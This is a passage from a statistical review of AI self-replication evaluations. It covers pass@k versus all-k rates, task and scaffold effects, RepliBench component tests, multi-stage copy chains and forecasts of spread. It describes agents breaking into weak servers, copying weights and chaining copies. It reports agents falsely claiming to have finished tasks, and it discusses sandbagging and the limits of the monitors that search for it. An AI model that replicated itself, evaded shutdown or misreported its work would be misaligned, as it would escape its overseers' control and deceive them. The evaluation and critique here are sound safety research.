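| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37% | 88% | 0% |

Grok has the highest score for at least one success and the lowest for eight out of eight, while GPT-6.1 Sol has the lowest for at least one and the highest for eight out of eight. Sol's successes are concentrated on fewer tasks, as in the OSWorld results. With only 25 tasks, the differences between the models are uncertain, but larger benchmarks also show a gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi-K3 attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. It solved 94% of them at least once, but only 18% on all 20 attempts.

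*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, interprets the first kind of score as capability and the second as reliability. This is reasonable if "capability" means what the current system can do with several tries. Milletarì and Kundu note that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model could do after further training.

### Matching the statistic to the risk

A count of systems with at least one verified success is suitable as an early warning that replication is possible at all. The single-attempt rate is better for comparing models or tracking progress over time, because pass@10 quickly approaches 100%. For open-weight models, that rate should exclude refusals, and the number of refusals should be reported beside it.

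A commercial model's success rate should account for both refusals and repeated attempts. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's single-attempt rate from 33% to 15%. But based on the same 82 runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) is 81%, so refusing more than half the time would do little to stop a user who can try ten times. This estimate assumes that each attempt uses a prompt drawn at random from the same mix. It would be too high if the user repeated a prompt that the model nearly always refuses, or if the company suspended the account after the first few attempts.

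All-k success matters when a single failure ends the process, as in a chain where each copy must produce the next. At an 81% success rate per step, five steps in a row would succeed about a third of the time, even if every copy were as capable as the original.

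## How much do the task, the environment and the scaffold change the rate?

Two teams that score and count their runs by the same rules can still report different rates for the same model because they set it different tasks. The end-to-end tests at Fudan University and the cluster tests by Zhang and colleagues included several of the same open-weight models. The table shows three of them. Two entries give only an upper limit of 70%, the highest rate of any system that Pan and colleagues tested in March 2025.

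| Model | Copy itself on the same device (December 2024) | Copy itself to another container (March 2025) | Relieve an overloaded service | Keep a service running during a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9/10 | 7/10 or lower | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5/10 | 7/10 or lower | 7/10 | 0/10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | not tested | 7/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |

Some of these differences are too large to attribute to chance, including Llama-3.1-70B's fall from 7/10 to 0/10 between the two cluster tasks (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.003) and Qwen2.5-32B's fall from 7/10 to 1/10 (p = 0.02). Others are well within sampling error. Llama's 5/10 and 7/10 could easily come from the same true rate (p = 0.65), and a drop from 9/10 to 7/10 for Qwen2.5-72B would not show that the March 2025 task was harder for it than the earlier one (p = 0.58).

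Similar rates can be just as misleading when the tasks differ. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9/10 trials of a test that required it to start a second copy of itself. Its 10/10 in another test doesn't confirm that result, because there it only had to request a copy from the cluster's management software.

GPT-4o shows the widest gap between evaluations. It scored 0% across 100 trials of OpenAI's replication-related tasks. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a later version replicated in 10 of 10 trials of the workload task and 9 of 10 of the shutdown task. Most of that gap must come from the tasks, because OpenAI's included loading an open model, whereas a copy of GPT-4o on the cluster Zhang and colleagues used contained no model.

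Rankings change with the task as well. Qwen2.5-32B did at least as well as Qwen2.5-72B in March 2025 but much worse in the workload task (4/10 against 10/10, p = 0.01). Llama-3.3-70B passed more milestones than Llama-3.1-70B in March 2025, but it made no copies in ten trials of the workload task, while the older model made copies in seven. The order reversed again in the shutdown task, where the newer model succeeded four times and the older model never did, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

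### What changed between the tests

In the December 2024 task, the agent made its copy on the device where it was already running, so the software the model needed was already there. The March 2025 task added a separate container with its own login, missing software, a file transfer and a time limit.

The new container's single 80-gigabyte graphics processor may also have mattered. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen2.5-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes and Qwen2.5-32B about 66. The smaller model fits on the processor uncompressed, but the larger one has to be compressed or run partly from slower memory, and an agent that doesn't account for this will start a server that crashes. This could help explain why the smaller model did so well, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Large-2411 is larger than both and also reached 70%.

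Pan and colleagues also report successful runs on harsher targets, with incomplete software, restricted network access or too little disk space. These runs show that replication was still possible, but not how much the obstacles lowered the rate.

The cluster tests differ from both Fudan tests in almost every respect. The agents had direct permission to change the cluster, the management software did the copying, and the instructions never mentioned replication. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0/10 in the shutdown task. The milestones show that in all ten trials it noticed its service was losing instances and decided to act, but failed to launch a new one. Its 0% therefore reflects a failure of execution in this environment rather than a lack of inclination caused by the missing instruction.

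Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure that recurred in their tests:

- An agent misread the state of the system. GPT-4o, for instance, tried to enlarge a service that did not exist.
- An agent acted on the wrong target. Qwen3-8B picked the first service in alphabetical order instead of its own.
- An agent kept checking the measurements and never acted, until the trial timed out.

These errors depend on details of the environment that a summary of the task would probably omit. If Qwen3-8B's service had come first alphabetically, or had been the only one on the cluster, the same careless command would have produced a success.

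With so many changes at once, nobody can tell from the published rates how much each one contributed. A factorial experiment would separate their effects. Suppose a team tests a separate target, missing software and a short time limit in all eight combinations, with ten trials each. Each obstacle is then present in 40 trials and absent in 40, so the same 80 trials serve for all three comparisons. If the rates are near 50%, each estimated effect has a 95% margin of about 22 percentage points. The team would need 160 trials to reach the same precision by adding one obstacle at a time to a common baseline.

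The factorial design can also show whether obstacles interact. For example, missing software might lower the success rate slightly when the agent has plenty of time but much more when time is short. But the margin of error for an interaction between two obstacles is about twice as wide as for the effect of one obstacle, so 80 trials would detect only very large interactions.

### Changing only the instructions

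Zhang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they changed only the instructions for the workload task. In one variant, they told the agent not to use cluster resources. In the other, they also told it that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed. They ran ten trials of each model under each set of instructions.

| Model | Standard instructions | Prohibition | Prohibition and shutdown threat |
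|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| o4-mini | 9/10 | 2/10 | 3/10 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 10/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

The prohibition clearly lowered the rate for two of the models. The rate fell by 70 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini (95% interval 27 to 86, p = 0.005) and by 100 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (95% interval 61 to 100, p < 0.001). Even ten trials are enough to detect differences this large.

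Neither model lost any ability under the prohibition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still checked its service in every trial but never prepared a copy. o4-mini decided to make a copy in two trials and succeeded both times. Applying the usual formula for zero successes to Claude's 0/10 gives a true rate below about 30%. That bound is correct for these instructions but badly wrong as a limit on what the model can do.

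The prohibition also conflicted with the task. Adding an instance to relieve an overload uses cluster resources, so an agent had to disobey one of the two instructions or relieve the overload some other way. Claude Sonnet 4 apparently gave priority to the service, making copies in every trial but never more than the task required. According to the paper's discussion, the Claude models stopped replicating altogether, but its results table shows this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

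o4-mini's replication rate rose from 20% to 30% when Zhang and colleagues added the threat, a difference of one trial. They argue from this that pressure to survive can override a prohibition. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 43, so the data are compatible with almost any moderate effect in either direction. o4-mini also made too many copies in two trials with the threat and in none without it, but chance could explain this difference too (p = 0.47). The other three models' replication rates did not rise.

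The experiment also did not test the threat alone, because the prohibition stayed in force. o4-mini's fall from 90% to 30% therefore does not show that threatening a model makes it replicate less. Separating the two effects would require a fourth set of instructions, with the threat but without the prohibition.

### Does a better scaffold explain the higher rates?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind concluded from their own tests that their models were still far from replicating themselves. Pan and colleagues got successful replications from models that they note rank well below OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.0 on public leaderboards. They suggest that their scaffold is part of the reason, because it made the model plan three steps ahead and divided its thinking into separate parts. They also criticise the two companies for publishing too little about their scaffolds for anyone else to repeat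 the tests.

The criticism about disclosure is fair, and the explanation is plausible. If weaker models get better results, something other than the model must be responsible. But both the tasks and the scaffolds differed. The abstract of the March 2025 paper calls the evaluation protocol "the same", but the companies mostly tested separate skills, while Pan and colleagues tested one complete replication. Some of the companies' tasks, such as building an authenticated proxy, are not among the milestones of that replication, so a model could fail them and still be able to copy itself.

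The cluster tests show that changing the task alone can greatly change the rate. Zhang and colleagues used the same scaffold for every model, a five-part thinking process nearly identical to the Fudan group's. Llama-3.1-70B's rate still went from 70% to 0% when the task changed. A large difference in rates between two studies is therefore weak evidence about their scaffolds unless the tasks match.

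The direct test would be to run one model on one task under both scaffolds. A team would need about 95 trials per scaffold to detect an increase from 40% to 60% with 80% power, but only about ten per scaffold to detect an increase from 10% to 70%, which is closer to the disputed difference.

Scaffolds can affect results. Buchanan and colleagues found a 20-point gap between two of them on Terminal-Bench. In a replication test, a scaffold that manages the context window better might prevent some of the failures that Air and colleagues saw when the window filled up, but it will not speed up a slow file transfer or supply a missing password.

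The right scaffold depends on the question. A common scaffold is fairer for comparing models, and Zhang and colleagues kept theirs simple for this reason. It can still favour some models over others, since a rigid answer format penalises a model that often breaks it. The best available scaffold is more informative for warning about what a model could do with a skilled user, because a determined user would look for it.

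If a team tests several scaffolds and reports the best score, that score will tend to overstate the scaffold's true rate. Suppose the team tries five scaffolds with ten trials each, and the true rate is 50% under all of them. The probability that one scaffold succeeds in at most 6 of its 10 trials is 0.83, and the probability that all five do is 0.83^5, or 0.39. So there is a 61% chance that at least one scaffold scores 7/10 or more by luck. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold with one set of trials and measuring its rate with a new set.

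Zhang and colleagues report that models which reason before acting are less likely to make too many copies. In the workload task, Qwen3-8B did so in 50% of trials with reasoning and 70% without, and Qwen3-32B did so in 80% with reasoning and 100% without. The logs show a behavior that may explain the difference. After adding one copy, Qwen3-8B with reasoning checked whether the copy was running before it added more, while the version without reasoning went straight to a larger number. The effect may well be real, but the difference in each comparison is two trials (p = 0.65 and p = 0.47).

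### How much do weak targets raise the rate?

Replication tests also differ from real-world conditions in how well the targets are defended. Air and colleagues used deliberately vulnerable servers. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such environments to "soft jelly" in comments to *The Guardian*, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He considers the research valuable but thinks the results might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

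The milestone counts support part of his objection. Claude Opus 4.6 gained control of the first target in 35 of 36 compliant runs, and the other Claude and GPT models in the earlier table did so in at least 91% of theirs. The first step was so easy for these models that it hardly affected their rates. If Opus 4.6 could enter only half of its targets but still completed the remaining steps as often as before (29 of 35), its rate would fall from 81% to about 41%. Monitoring could lower the rate further, since a defender might notice and interrupt a transfer of 119 gigabytes.

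Palisade Research tested four types of server weakness, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in between 6% and 19% of attempts. Its results against the first two targets are within sampling error of each other (p = 0.10), and the change in refusals between those rounds suggests that the type of weakness was not the only difference. Testing more weak servers also provides little evidence about success rates against defended ones.

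In the same coverage, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that a rogue AI could soon copy itself to thousands of computers, and that nobody would then be able to shut it down. His forecast is about future systems, so it doesn't answer O'Reilly's point about what the present rates mean. The two views are compatible, because a rate from a weak target can greatly overstate the present danger and still be a good way to follow the trend, provided the target stays the same.

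In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts consider criminals who use agents to automate known techniques a greater concern than a rogue AI acting on its own. Weak targets are less artificial for that threat than they seem, because a criminal can search for neglected machines and ignore the rest. The measured rate then describes what happens once the agent has found such a machine, and it has to be combined with an estimate of how common these machines are.

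Zhang and colleagues defend their simplifications by comparing them to crash tests, which use artificial collisions but still lead to safer cars. The comparison is apt, but such tests have limits. A crash test can show which of two cars protects its driver better, but not how many drivers will die next year. The researchers also argue that many individual developers and small teams give agents direct access to a cluster without the controls a large company would have, and they mention one user whose misconfigured agent kept adding instances without limit. That incident shows that the behaviour is possible outside the laboratory, but not how often it happens.

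A test can also be easier than it looks when the model already knows the software. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory helped it succeed. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the model learned the code in training.

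In a replication test that uses well-known software, an agent can also benefit from what it remembers about that software. This isn't always a fault in the test, because real machines run well-known software too and a real replicator would have the same advantage. The rate is misleading when a team presents it as a measure of how well an agent copes with unfamiliar systems.

### Anthropic's test on simulated household devices

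A single headline can combine several of these choices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman examined whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI. They conclude that small models may be only months away from being able to do so.

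The study tested the parts of this scenario in separate experiments. In one, a model with nine billion parameters had to get a model server running on nine kinds of hardware, from small hobbyist boards to data-centre processors, and succeeded on eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

Another experiment tested whether an agent could spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 set up a model server on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. The rate of complete success was therefore 80%, with a Wilson interval of 38% to 96%. The per-device rate was 98% (39 of 40), but the devices in each trial belong to the same chain of events, so they are not 40 independent results.

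Four simplifications made the network task easier than the scenario in the headline:

- The devices were emulations on cloud servers, with none of the slowness of a real television box.
- The researchers had left the devices open to outside connections, so the agent had no real protection to overcome.
- GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server because the simulated devices could not hold it.
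- The agent installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in place of its own weights.

The last two matter most to whether this counts as self-replication. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, and the model it installed is a poor candidate for continuing the process. In the cluster tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B made no copies in 20 trials. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the study completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 to direct it. No model in the study that fitted on the devices could therefore do the whole task. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge both the simplifications and this gap, writing that models of up to 30 billion parameters can carry out many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

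Speed is a further obstacle. Anthropic took measurements on real television boxes that cost about $55 each and estimated that the nine-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a server on a new device. A larger model, spread over 15 boxes, would need 71 to 150 hours. Both would score 0% under the two-hour limit that Pan and colleagues used. A realistic limit depends on the environment, and it would be much longer in this scenario, because a laboratory supervisor might well step in within two hours but the owner of a television box might not check it for a week.

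Outside experts take the scenario seriously but doubt how much the experiments add. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, says he expects self-replicating models to appear eventually. But he points out that the network was emulated and that getting into each device was trivial. He also thinks "self-replicating" is partly a misnomer, because Anthropic's scenario involves splitting a model across several devices. He would consider it new for an AI to adapt malicious software to each type of device, which so far has taken human work, but he does not find Anthropic's demonstration of this compelling. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, would have put the point of serious concern in summer 2027, somewhat later than Anthropic does.

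Anthropic's date, the end of 2026, is a projection. Zhou and Freeman assume that small models will keep improving at their historical rate and will be able to replicate in the simplified test once they match GLM-5.2. According to Tom's Hardware, they measured this progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for general ability. General ability is at best a rough guide to replication, as Llama-3.3-70B's ten failures in the workload task show. Even if the projection is right, it applies to a network of open, simulated devices. The experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

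## What can component scores and single copies tell us about the whole process?

Tests of the separate parts of replication, like those Anthropic's researchers ran, show which abilities a model has but not whether it can combine them. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* consists entirely of such component tests. Its developers chose the tasks with a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the conditions that would produce it. They identified four abilities that an agent would need and divided each into smaller skills until a single test could measure each one.

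| Domain | What the agent must be able to do | Example of a task family |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power for new copies | Open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Install itself on new systems | Install a model and an agent program across a network, and have the copy do the same |
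| Persistence | Keep its access to the new machines and stay outside human control | Build a system that controls a network of machines, to a fixed specification |

The benchmark has 20 task families. A diagram in the Institute's summary gives a total of 86 tasks, but the introduction gives 65. The agents work in a closed environment that, wherever possible, simulates services such as payment processors and cloud providers. Families can include variants of different difficulty. In the family on obtaining weights, for example, the strength of the security measures varies.

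The Institute tested seven models and scored them by pass@10. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only nine when tested on the hardest variants.

The models did well on tasks with clearly defined interfaces, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud provider or making a cryptocurrency payment. They failed completely at a simulated "Know Your Customer" check, the proof of identity that financial companies require. They also struggled to set up agents that would keep running and to get past more realistic protections around the weights.

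### What rose from 5% to 60%?

The best-known figures from RepliBench use a different statistic and cover only 11 of the 20 evaluations. For each task, AISI calculated the share of ten attempts that succeeded, then averaged these shares over the tasks. AISI reports that the best model from early 2023 averaged less than 5%, and that two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

This average is not comparable with the result of 15 families out of 20. A model that succeeded in 10% of attempts at every task would average 10%, but its pass@10 would be 65% on every task, so it would pass all 20 families by the other measure.

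The rise of more than 55 percentage points is much too large to be due to chance. AISI calculates the standard error by treating each task as one observation, which allows for differences between tasks. With 11 tasks and an average of 60%, that standard error cannot exceed about 16 percentage points, whatever the individual scores are.

The 60% is an average across tasks, not a replication rate. Suppose replication requires all 11 tasks. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on seven of them and never on the other four averages 60% but cannot replicate. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has the same average, and if the tasks are independent, it completes all 11 in about 0.4% of attempts. AISI's results are closer to the first case, since the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

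### When does a failed component show inability?

The AI Security Institute infers that models which "can't perform all these tasks" probably can't replicate. It does not claim that models with good scores can. Developers could use failure on these tasks as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

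If a component is necessary for replication, the replication rate cannot exceed the component's success rate, because every successful replication includes a success at that component. An agent that obtains computing power in 5% of attempts can replicate in at most 5%, however good its other skills are.

Which components a model needs depends on how it replicates. An agent that rents machines may have to prove its identity, but the agents in Air and colleagues' tests broke into machines instead of paying for them. A model could therefore fail every identity check in RepliBench and still replicate. A human accomplice could also pass the check for it, and the Institute describes the check as a barrier for models "without human enablers". Similarly, an open-weight model does not need to extract its weights from a protected environment.

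Even a narrowly defined step can turn out to be optional. Air and colleagues list logging in to the target as a milestone before gaining full control of it. Against their second target, 90 of 114 runs logged in but 107 gained full control, so at least 17 gained control without logging in. An evaluator who tested only the log-in, and assumed it was necessary, would have put the upper limit for full control at 79%, when the actual rate was 94%.

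A claim of inability has to cover every route. If an agent can either rent a machine or take one over, its success rate for obtaining a machine is at least as high as its rate on the better route, so a score of 0% on renting doesn't limit the overall rate. The Institute allows for this by restricting its claim to "the model we are considering", meaning its own breakdown of the process, which may leave out a route that nobody has thought of.

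A model can also fail a task that it is able to do. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI says it may underestimate models' abilities because it often cannot train them further, does not give them the maximum computing power while they work, and does not always build a special scaffold. Some RepliBench agents took no action but claimed to have finished their tasks. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, skipped steps that seemed unethical, or stopped early despite instructions not to.

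Models could in principle fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of this, and found none in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming. That makes widespread sandbagging less likely, but the monitor could not detect a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention.

Better tools can also remove a barrier even when the model using them stays the same. The Institute expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially because companies had released better image generators after the tests, so a safety case that relied on agents failing that check would soon have been out of date. Failure is much better evidence when every plausible route requires the component, the team has made a serious effort at elicitation, and the agent has failed many more than ten times.

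### Why do component scores not simply multiply?

The reverse inference, from success on every component to success at the whole process, is weaker. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean a model could self-replicate.

Suppose replication has five components and an agent succeeds at each in 90% of separate tests. If the components are independent, the rate for all five is

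0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or 59%. But separate tests don't show whether the failures would happen in the same runs. If they all fall in the same 10% of runs, the other 90% succeed at everything. If no run fails at more than one component, the five groups of failures together take up 50% of the runs, and the remaining 50% succeed. For n components with rates p₁ to pₙ, the limits are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ rate for all components ≤ the smallest p

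With ten components at 90%, independence gives 35%, but the possible range is 0% to 90%.

Even these limits assume that a component is as difficult in a full run as in its own test. A component test starts from a prepared state, whereas an agent in a full run starts each step from the state it left after the previous one, including its mistakes and a partly filled context window. Suppose the first four components are independent and keep their success rates of 90%, but the fifth falls to 60% when the other four have succeeded. The full run then succeeds 39% of the time, below the supposed minimum of 50%.

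Some steps occur only in the full process. When Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked Air and colleagues' third target, it gained control in 90 runs but started the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, in only 29. Separate tests of breaking in and copying would have missed this main cause of failure, because the break-in test would have counted those 90 runs as successes and the copying test would have begun with the second agent already running.

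Failing to combine steps is also different from lacking a skill, and news reports can confuse the two. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report on the Anthropic study, says small models "could complete the many steps needed for replication" but struggled with the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman claim only that these models complete many of the steps. The models may therefore fail partly because they cannot yet do some of the remaining steps.

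A pass@10 score of 50% means a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt. If replication requires four components with that score and the agent gets one attempt at each, it succeeds about once in 50,000 runs, assuming independence. If it can try each component up to ten times, it succeeds in about 6% of runs. The relevant figure depends on whether the agent can repeat a failed step. It can usually restart a server that crashed, but it may not get a second chance after an administrator has noticed it.

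Component tests don't necessarily save effort. With ten trials of each of the five components, the estimate of 59% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, even if the components are independent. Ten end-to-end trials would give a standard error of about 16 points without assuming independence. The main advantage of component tests is that they show which skill is missing, and they still provide information when no agent can complete the whole process.

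### Milestones from the same run

Milestone rates do multiply if they come from the same runs and each rate counts only the runs that reached the previous milestone. These are conditional probabilities, and for three steps the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The rule holds even if the steps are not independent. The table shows counts for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at the three stages of Air and colleagues' chain experiments. Each stage had a different target.

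| Milestone | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant runs | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Gained control of the target | 30 | 107 | 90 |
| Started the second agent | 15 | 57 | 29 |
| Found the model files | 12 | 49 | 24 |
| Copied the weights | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| Started a model server | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Had a responding copy | 9 | 10 | 6 |

For stage 3, the calculation is 90/94 × 29/90 × 24/29 × 16/24 × 12/16 × 6/12. Everything cancels except the 6 and the 94, leaving 6/94, or 6%.

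A conditional rate from one set of runs can't safely be applied to another. At stage 1, the agent produced a responding copy in 9 of the 30 runs in which it gained control of the target (30%). It gained control much more often at stage 3, in 96% of runs, but only 6 of those 90 runs went on to succeed. The final rate at stage 3 was therefore 6%, whereas applying the stage 1 rate would have predicted 29% (0.96 × 0.30). The difference between 9/30 and 6/90 is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.002). An easier first step may let weaker runs through to the later steps, and the targets and prompts also differed between stages.

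### From one copy to a chain

Most studies count a trial as a success if the AI system makes a single copy, but a system spreads only if its copies make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this in stages. After a successful trial, they saved the state of the target machine, and they started the next stage from saved states. The later stages therefore measured how often an existing copy could produce another.

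Multiplying the three success rates, 9/47, 10/114 and 6/94, gives an estimate that 0.11% of chains, or roughly one in 930, would get through all three stages with one attempt at each. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 0.3%. Statisticians use the same method, known as splitting, to study rare events. Here, 255 compliant runs produced an estimate that would have taken thousands of complete chains to obtain directly.

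The estimate depends on several conditions:

- The saved copies must be typical of successful ones. If most runs at a later stage began from the same saved copy, they shared its strengths and faults, and the interval should be wider.
- The product leaves out refusals, although a refusal would also end a chain. Counting them as failures changes the rates to 9/124, 10/114 and 6/421, and the product to about one in 11,000.
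- The researchers' software usually restored the copy and launched it at the next stage. In the variant where the agent had to launch the next one itself, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate was 6%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 1 of 16 runs.

If a copy could make ten independent attempts at each stage, the chance of completing all three would rise to about 26%. Multiplying single-attempt rates therefore gives the chance of success for an agent that stops at its first failure, and an agent that keeps trying could do better.

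The target changed at every stage, so the fall in success rates from 19% to 9% to 6% does not show that copies get worse with each generation. Air and colleagues believe that the copies mostly kept the original's abilities. To test this, a team would have to run a fresh installation and a copy against the same target with the same prompts.

Air and colleagues also ran one chain without saved states. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped the experiment after the third copy, which was still working.

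That run shows that a chain of three copies is possible under the test conditions, but it does not provide a useful rate. The paper describes one launch and mentions no others, so it is unclear whether earlier attempts failed. Even if this was the only attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for one success in one attempt is 2.5% to 100%. In the main tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of compliant runs against the first target. At that rate, it would complete three steps in a row about 4% of the time. The researchers may have been lucky, they may have made other attempts, or the success rate may have been higher in this set-up. Running 20 such chains and reporting the length of each would help to distinguish these explanations.

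Several copies in one trial do not necessarily form a chain, in which each copy makes the next. In the Anthropic study, GLM-5.2 directed all the copying from a separate server, so the trials tested only whether one controller could make eight copies. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who argued that the experiments showed no self-replication. He is right, at least if self-replication means making copies that can themselves reproduce.

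### How errors grow in forecasts of spread

Palisade Research has published a simulator that projects how far an agent could spread, based on the success rates and replication times it measured in its tests. In one simulated scenario, Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The researchers call this an upper limit because the scenario assumes unlimited targets as weak as those in the tests.

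Air and colleagues' paper lists the simulator's settings (the number of targets, the network speed, the length of time and the success rate) but does not give its formula. A simple model produces almost the same number. Suppose every running system makes one attempt per period, succeeds with probability p, and never stops running. Each period then multiplies the expected number of systems by 1 + p, and after n periods there are

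N = (1 + p)^n

Air and colleagues report that each attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes. At the midpoint of 45 minutes, 12 hours contain 16 periods. With p = 0.81, N is about 13,000. The close match suggests that the simulator works in a similar way, but does not confirm it.

A small error in p changes the forecast more with every period. If p is 81%, one extra percentage point raises the forecast by about 9%. The table shows how the forecast changes with p and other assumptions.

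| Assumptions | Systems running after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 81% success, 45 minutes per attempt | 13,000 |
| 65% success (lower limit of the interval for 29/36) | 3,000 |
| 90% success (upper limit) | 29,000 |
| 29/40, counting refusals as failures | 6,100 |
| 81% success, 60 minutes per attempt | 1,200 |
| 81% success, 30 minutes per attempt | 1.5 million |
| 81% success, only 1,000 vulnerable machines | 1,000 |
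| 81% for the original, 19% for its copies | 66 |

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's success rate is 25 points wide, which corresponds to a nearly tenfold range in the forecast. Replication time matters even more, because the reported range of 30 to 60 minutes changes the forecast by a factor of more than 1,000. A precise forecast would therefore need precise timings as well as more trials. Chance within a single outbreak is a smaller source of error. If the success rate were known to be 81%, the number of systems would still vary between outbreaks, with a standard deviation of about 4,300.

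The last row of the table matters most for the scenario that The Decoder describes, because Opus 4.6 installed the weaker Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying itself. If the original Opus agent continued to succeed in 81% of attempts and the Qwen copies succeeded in 19%, there would be about 66 systems after 12 hours instead of 13,000. Reaching 13,000 would require every copy to be as capable as Opus, which requires either the Opus weights or continued access to Anthropic's servers.

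Targets would also run out. The row with 1,000 vulnerable machines assumes that agents choose among them at random and waste any attempt on a machine that already has a copy. The success rate then has little effect on the result after 12 hours, with 65% giving about 890 systems and 90% giving nearly 1,000. The result depends mainly on how many suitable machines there are and whether agents can find them. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck, because a target needs both powerful graphics processors and a weakness that the agent can exploit. They did not test this step.

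The simple model also leaves out any defence. Growth would stop if defenders removed more than p/(1 + p) of all copies in each period, which is 45% for p = 0.81 and 16% for p = 0.19. Human teams would find it very difficult to remove 45% of copies every 45 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

Much slower spread would give defenders more time. At 81% success and 45 minutes per attempt, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap household devices to need days. With a doubling time of two days, the number of copies would grow by only about 19% in the 12 hours of the Palisade scenario.

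## What would another team need to reproduce a reported rate?

A modest error in a replication rate can change forecasts of spread several-fold, so a second team has good reason to check the rate before anyone relies on it. The team can recompute the rate by rescoring the records of the original trials, which can uncover mistakes in scoring or arithmetic. It can rerun the same test with fresh trials, which shows whether the result depended on luck or on something peculiar to the original laboratory. It can also design a new test of the same claim to find out whether the conclusion holds beyond one task.

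A successful rerun doesn't have to give the same number. Qwen2.5-72B scored 9/10 in December 2024. Suppose a second team ran another ten trials under identical conditions. If every true rate was equally plausible before the original test, the new score would have a 98% probability of being at least 5/10. A score of 5/10 therefore wouldn't contradict the original, even though it would look like a failed reproduction. The second team should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then test the difference between the two rates.

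### What have the researchers released?

The table covers what the main publications contain. A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did in one run.

| Publication | Results | Materials | Missing from the publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Successes for both models | Scaffold design, log of one successful run | Logs of the other 19 main trials |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Some rates in the text, others only in charts | Scaffold design, task text, hardware, reset steps | Trial logs, address of the scaffold's code |
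| AI Security Institute, summary of RepliBench | Combined scores | Example tasks, name of the open-source framework | The full tasks, trial logs |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Rates for 21 models | Prompts, source code in a supplement, dated versions of many models | A complete set of trial logs |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Counts for each model and milestone | Links to code, prompts, set-up scripts and traces | Sampling settings, time limit, numerical precision |

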